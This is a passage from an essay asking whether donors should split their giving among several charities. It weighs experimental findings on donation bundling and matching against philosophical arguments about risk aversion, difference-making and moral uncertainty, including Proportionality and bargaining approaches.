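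That second experiment also bears on Felix Salmon's objection that donors who split may give more in total. In *On giving to charity*, he imagined giving his whole $1,000 for the year to cancer research and then hearing of an earthquake in Honduras. He would find another $500 to give, and he thought it would be bad if he didn't.

Soyer and Hogarth let some people divide their money among the Unicef campaigns and made others choose just one from the same list. These were the average gifts:

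| Campaigns on the list | Must choose one | May split |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | €18.80 | €22.70 |
| 13 | €17.90 | €25.50 |

Letting donors split their gifts raised the average gift by 21% with seven campaigns and by 42% with 13. Sharps and Schroeder found something similar with pets that needed veterinary care. People who considered four animals one at a time gave 42 cents of a 50-cent bonus, compared with 33 cents from those who saw only one animal. When people viewed the four as a single group, the larger number made no difference to how much they gave.

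So Salmon was right that the total can grow. But a 21% increase makes up for splitting the money evenly only if the second charity is at least about two-thirds as effective as the first. The second charity would roughly meet that threshold if laypeople were right about how much charities differ, but it would fall far short if the experts are right.

These experiments also used small windfalls on a single occasion. A donor who gives more today might give less next month, perhaps because she feels she has done her share. *Are charities in competition?* describes this possibility as sharply diminishing returns to a person's total giving, an effect that fades with time since the last gift.

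### When a split does more good

Most people would not give everything to the best charity, which is the alternative to splitting considered so far. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) compare the typical donor to someone choosing a restaurant, who follows her own taste and feels no duty to consult the evidence. If such a donor gives only to her favourite charity, persuading her to split could do a great deal of good.

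In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) tested this with 895 Americans. Each person named a favourite charity. One group could give only to that charity, while the other groups also read about Deworm the World, which treats parasitic worms, and were told that experts considered it about 100 times as effective as a typical charity. Everyone then decided how much of $100 to give away and how much to keep, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision.

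The main comparison was between people who had to choose one charity and people who could also choose a "bundle", an even split between the two:

| Choice | No bundle on offer | Bundle on offer |
|---|---|---|
| All to the favourite | 82.3% | 45.6% |
| Even split | Not available | 51.6% |
| All to Deworm the World | 17.7% | 2.7% |

Average gifts to Deworm the World rose 76%, from $8.23 to $14.51. The total that people gave didn't change, so the gain came from moving money between charities, not from the larger gifts that Salmon had in mind.

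Offering the bundle cut the share of donors who gave everything to their favourite by about 37 percentage points, and the share who gave everything to Deworm the World by 15. Suppose the favourite does one unit of good per $100 and Deworm the World does 100. A donor who splits $100 evenly between them does 50.5 units of good, which is 49.5 more than if she had given it all to her favourite and 49.5 less than if she had given it all to Deworm the World. When gifts are the same size, offering the bundle therefore does more good overall if it draws more donors from the favourite than from Deworm the World, and here it drew more than twice as many.

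In some groups, offering a bundle that splits the gift between charities might not raise more money for the effective one. When Caviola and Greene ran the experiment in India, 42.1% of people chose the effective charity even without a bundle on offer, and adding one didn't increase the money that charity received. Among committed effective altruists, a bundle would probably reduce that amount.

A general taste for variety doesn't fully explain why people like the bundle so much. When 227 people chose among three bundles, each pairing their favourite charity with another, 56% picked the one whose second charity the researchers had described as highly effective, and 21% picked the one with a "popular" charity.

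A better explanation is that donors care most about the first part of a gift to their favourite charity. In a further study, 242 people chose between giving everything to their favourite and accepting a bundle. Raising the favourite's share of the bundle from 10% to 40% increased acceptance from 31% to 46%, but raising it from 60% to 90% increased acceptance only from 59% to 64%. This fits Null's account of warm glow, in which a donor who has given half her donation to the local hospice may get little more satisfaction from giving it the other half.

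Caviola and Greene then built a website, Giving Multiplier, where donors divide a gift between a favourite charity and one from a list of highly effective charities. The site adds matching money, and the matching rate rises as donors give more to the effective charity. Some donors put the part of their gift meant for the effective charity into the matching fund instead. In a separate experiment, matching had raised gifts to the effective charity by 55%, from $17.77 to $27.47 per person, at a cost of $3.73 in matching funds.

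In its first 14 months the site raised more than $1.5 million. Among the donors who agreed to share their data, 73% of the money went to the effective charities, and 65% went to ones the donors said they wouldn't otherwise have supported. There was no control group, so these figures depend on donors' own accounts of what they would have done. About a quarter of donors had already heard of the effective charity they chose. Any of them who would otherwise have given it the whole sum did less good by splitting, unless the matching money made up the difference.

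## Does uncertainty justify splitting?

In most of the experiments, researchers told people which charity did more good. Donors outside the experiments have to judge for themselves, and they may doubt whether a charity works or be unsure what counts as doing good. On Landsburg's view, such a donor should still give everything to the charity she guesses is best. Some philosophers think uncertainty can give her a reason to split her gift, even if her only aim is to do good.

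### Uncertainty about results

Suppose that giving $50,000 to charity A has a 50% chance of saving ten lives and otherwise saves none, while giving the same sum to charity B has a 50% chance of saving eight lives and otherwise saves none. The two outcomes are independent.

| Gift of $50,000 | Possible lives saved | Average | Standard deviation | Chance of saving nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 10 or 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
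| Even split | 9, 5, 4 or 0 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 25% |
| All to B | 8 or 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 50% |

Splitting makes the result much less variable but saves half a life less on average, so a donor who goes by expected value should give everything to A.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, defends a different way of adding up the possibilities. The donor starts from the worst result and adds each improvement on it, weighted according to her chance of doing at least that well. Under expected value the weight is simply the probability. A cautious donor might use the probability squared, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25% of it. Giving everything to A then scores 0.25 × 10, or 2.5. An even split has a 75% chance of saving at least four people, a 50% chance of saving at least one more, and a 25% chance of saving another four on top, so it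 scores

0.75² × 4 + 0.5² × 1 + 0.25² × 4 = 2.75

and the cautious donor splits. Her reason disappears if the charities succeed or fail together, because the split then saves nine people or none and scores 2.25. It is strongest if exactly one of them will work, as might happen with two research programmes that rest on rival theories of what causes Alzheimer's disease. The split would then save at least four people for certain and score 4.25.

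Buchak makes a similar case for donors who dislike not knowing the probabilities. Suppose one scientific model gives the first programme a 25% chance of success and the second a 75% chance, and a rival model reverses the figures. Whichever programme a donor picks, its chance of success may be only 25%. If she divides her money equally between the two, the average chance is 50% under either model.

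But these calculations treat the rest of the world as fixed. If donors have already given A $5 million and A doesn't work, one more wasted gift makes a bad outcome only imperceptibly worse. Buchak accepts that a cautious donor who considers this wider uncertainty may do better to give to only one charity. For example, if one vitamin charity protects people against a disease that may be spreading and another makes healthy people a little healthier, the donor should give everything to the first, because it insures against the worst outcome. If other donors have already given much more to A than to B, she should give everything to B.

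For a small gift, Landsburg's straight-line approximation will usually work for a cautious donor too. Caution may change which charity ranks first, but that charity should still get all the money. Buchak thinks splitting is still the best hedge in some cases, such as when donors consider the combined effect of all their gifts. But splitting can be right for a large group of donors without being right for each member.

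Snowden rejects the caution itself, arguing that people may be risk-averse about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they gamble with other people's. A simple case supports him. Suppose A and B work in the same district, where 1,000 people have a fatal disease. Each patient's chance of being saved is 0.5% if the donor gives everything to A and 0.45% if she splits. Even the most cautious patient would want her to give everything to A, since each will either live or die and A offers the better chance of living. If she split, she would be protecting herself from a bad result by lowering every patient's chance of survival.

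The case is less clear when the charities serve different people, because B's patients would rather the donor split her gift. Buchak also suggests that donors might adopt the risk attitudes of the people they are trying to help, many of whom are cautious. The example of the patients shows that adopting cautious attitudes needn't lead to splitting.

In an earlier paper, *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason...* (2015), Snowden concluded that a single gift should go to one charity, but that avoiding risk in the short term might keep a donor motivated to give later. Disappointment, for example, could reduce that motivation. Suppose a donor plans ten yearly gifts with the odds in the table, and each year in which she saves nobody carries a 10% chance that she stops giving for good. Over the ten years, splitting would save about 40.3 lives and concentrating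 about 40.1. If the chance of stopping is 20%, splitting would save about 36 lives and concentrating about 33.

This is a good argument for a donor who knows she is easily discouraged. But it depends on her finding out that her gift failed, and few donors learn what their own gifts achieved.

### Wanting one's own gift to count

Many donors who say they are spreading their risk are worried that their own gift might achieve nothing. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion, because the risk concerns the good that one's own gift does, not how well the world goes overall. Donors with this aversion leave out everything that other people do, so splitting appeals to them even when their gifts are tiny.

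Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that someone with this attitude isn't purely benevolent, meaning that she doesn't simply prefer whatever makes the world better. In their main example, a coin toss stands for whatever the donor can't predict. She can give to a steady charity or a risky one, and x is a small positive number:

| | Heads | Tails |
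|---|---|---|
| State of the world if she gives nothing | 10 | 0 |
| State of the world if she gives to the steady charity | 20 | 10 |
| State of the world if she gives to the risky charity | 10 | 20 + x |
| Good she does through the steady charity | 10 | 10 |
| Good she does through the risky charity | 0 | 20 + x |

Let x be 2. If she gives to the steady charity, the world ends up at 10 or 20, with equal chances. If she gives to the risky one, it ends up at 10 or 22, also with equal chances. The risky charity stochastically dominates the steady one, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level, and a better chance of reaching some levels, here 21 and 22. The good result comes on tails instead of heads, but that shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about how the world ends up.

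A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference looks at the bottom two rows instead. The steady charity guarantees her 10, while the risky one gives her nothing or 22. If she is averse enough to that risk, she will choose the steady charity, although the other is better for the world. Greaves and colleagues show that for any donor with this aversion, some value of x is small enough to produce the mistake. It needn't be very small. If she values her own impact at its square root, she will choose the steady charity whenever x is below 20, and so can turn down a charity that would do almost twice as much good on average. (A footnote in the paper puts the limit at 2.5, which doesn't fit the table.)

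A donor who is cautious about the state of the world might still reasonably split her gift evenly between the two charities. This would leave the world at 15 or 16, which is worse on average than giving everything to the risky charity but avoids the outcome of 10. Wanting to be sure that her own gift had worked would not justify the split.

The same wish can also lead a group to a worse result. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does some slight harm, or a risky one that saves four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both donors take the risk, together they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. If each plays safe to avoid the chance of saving no one, they save the same number of lives but do the harm twice.

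Greaves and colleagues stop short of calling these preferences immoral. They suggest that many people who have them want their own lives to be meaningful, and they doubt that a donor who seeks meaning through benevolence can find it in a "semi-egoistic halfway house". *Better difference-making views* replies that the attitude can be repaired. One proposal is to ignore which side of the coin brings which result, and to compare the worst outcome of giving with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and the best with the best. In the example, the steady charity then adds 10 in both comparisons, while the risky one adds 10 and 12, so the donor correctly chooses the risky one. This removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why she should care so much about the part of the good that she brings about herself.

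### Uncertainty about what is good

So far the donor has known what she wants to achieve, but Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider one who doesn't. In their case Torn Up, Jane is giving away her fortune and can't decide between two moral theories. According to one, she should pay for deworming pills for children far away, and according to the other, she should support local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that Jane should follow what they call Proportionality, the view that a donor with x% confidence in a moral theory should spend x% of the money as that theory recommends.

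In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd gives the example of a donor with $1,000 who has 60% confidence in a view that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. Under Proportionality, she should give $600 to the first cause and $400 to the second.

The better-known rules usually tell her to pick one. If she follows her favourite theory, she acts on the view she finds most likely and gives everything to global health. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she scores each option on each view, weights the scores by her confidence and takes the option with the highest total. Suppose that $1,000 to either cause scores ten on the view that favours it and zero on the other:

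| Gift | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to global health | 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 |
| $1,000 to future generations | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 |
| $600 and $400 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 |

Global health wins, but helping future generations would win with a total of eight if it scored 20 on the view that favours it. As in Landsburg's algebra, the split never scores highest. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that this method supports a proportional split only by coincidence, such as when the options tie.

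They defend Proportionality by imagining a negotiation. Each moral view has a representative, who owns a share of the money equal to the donor's confidence in that view. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make deals, but only deals that benefit both sides. In Torn Up, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so each funds its own cause and the result is a proportional split.

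Sometimes they can do better. Suppose Jane is torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anybody is wrong. The first recommends a fertility charity and the second a contraception charity, and on each view the other's charity does as much harm as its own does good. An even split achieves nothing on either view. But both rate malaria nets as fairly good. Say that all her money would score +10 at a view's own charity, −10 at its rival's and +3 if it went on nets. The representatives choose the division that maximises

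(gain on the first view) × (gain on the second view)

where each gain is the improvement over what would happen without a deal. This formula, the Nash bargaining solution, sends everything to malaria nets.

The result changes if the donor has 60% confidence in the first view. Without a deal, $600 of every $1,000 would go to fertility and $400 to contraception, which scores +2 on the first view and −2 on the second. The formula now gives about $121 to fertility and $879 to nets, which raises the scores to about 3.8 and 1.4. So bargaining can lead to an even split, an uneven one or a single charity, depending on what the two views have in common.

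Proportionality also has an advantage over expected choiceworthiness when the stakes are enormous on one view. A donor might have 0.1% confidence in a religion on which her gift could save a soul from eternal damnation. If saving a soul matters astronomically more than saving a life, maximizing expected choiceworthiness could require her to give the religion everything, while under Proportionality she would give it $1 of her $1,000.

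### Objections to Proportionality

Supporters of expected choiceworthiness ask why moral doubt should be treated differently from factual doubt. A donor who is 60% sure that one pill works better than another doesn't normally buy them in a ratio of 60 to 40. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that she can measure both pills' results on the same scale, whereas rival moral theories may have no common scale. One theory might only permit and forbid actions, while another ranks every outcome by the happiness in it. They also think a morally uncertain person should look for a fair compromise, not the best bet. Their answer is convincing when the theories are very different, but weaker when, for example, both count years of healthy life and disagree only about how much extra weight to give to people nearby.

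Proportionality also ignores how much is at stake on each view. For the donor with $600 for global health and $400 for future generations, suppose that on the first view a dollar for future generations does 95% as much good as a dollar for global health, while on the second view a dollar for global health does no good. Moving the $600 to future generations would reduce the good done by about 3% on the first view and increase it by 150% on the second. But the representative of the second view has nothing to trade for the money, so it stays with global health.

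Considering more decisions together might give the views something to trade, but Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show that the result of bargaining can depend on which decisions the donor groups together. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between two moral views that disagree about which of these decisions matters much more. If she considers both at once, each view concedes the decision that matters less to it, so she lets the two die and funds work on extinction. If she considers them separately, the views have nothing to trade and bargaining settles neither decision. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves thought any way of grouping decisions would be arbitrary and tentatively preferred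 a version of expected choiceworthiness.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider together all the plans she can decide on now. For donors, this weakens the case for splitting any particular gift. Someone who can plan five years ahead could give to global health for three years and to future generations for two, dividing the money 60/40 without splitting any year's gift.

Splitting can also be reckless when half a project is useless. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. One moral view favours saving the giraffes and the other the canaries. If nobody blocks either shaft, six giraffes and 12 canaries survive, but blocking each shaft halfway would kill them all. Strict Proportionality recommends blocking both halfway, while the bargaining representatives would agree to leave the shafts alone.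 A donor would face much the same problem with two clinics that each need the whole gift to open.

### Does a foundation's reasoning apply to $1,000?

The best-known institution to split its money in roughly this way is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars. The foundation called its approach worldview diversification. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a worldview as a combination of positions on moral and factual questions. In their account, the foundation divides its confidence among several worldviews and gives some money to each. They find the stated rationale "somewhat imprecise". Giving some money to each worldview is a looser commitment than giving each a share equal to one's confidence in it.

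Worldviews combine moral and factual questions, so only some of the reasons for this approach apply to a person with $1,000. A foundation with billions can fill a charity's funding gap, and its choices can noticeably change how much a whole field depends on one theory being right. It therefore has reason to hedge against factual mistakes, and may have reason to split even if it maximises expected choiceworthiness. A gift of $1,000 is too small for either effect to matter much.

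Moral uncertainty is the main reason for splitting that also applies to small donors, since it doesn't depend on the size of the gift, but it is one of the most disputed. If Proportionality is right, a donor whose confidence is split 60/40 between two moral views should divide $1,000 in the same ratio as a foundation with the same confidence divides $1 billion. *Wheeling and dealing* argues that bargaining between moral views would justify something like worldview diversification, whereas expected choiceworthiness pushes donors towards longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority.

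If she is unsure only about the facts, the foundation's own giving further weakens her case for splitting. If the foundation already supports both approaches she is considering, her $1,000 would add almost nothing to the hedge, so she can give it all to the one where she thinks it will do more good.
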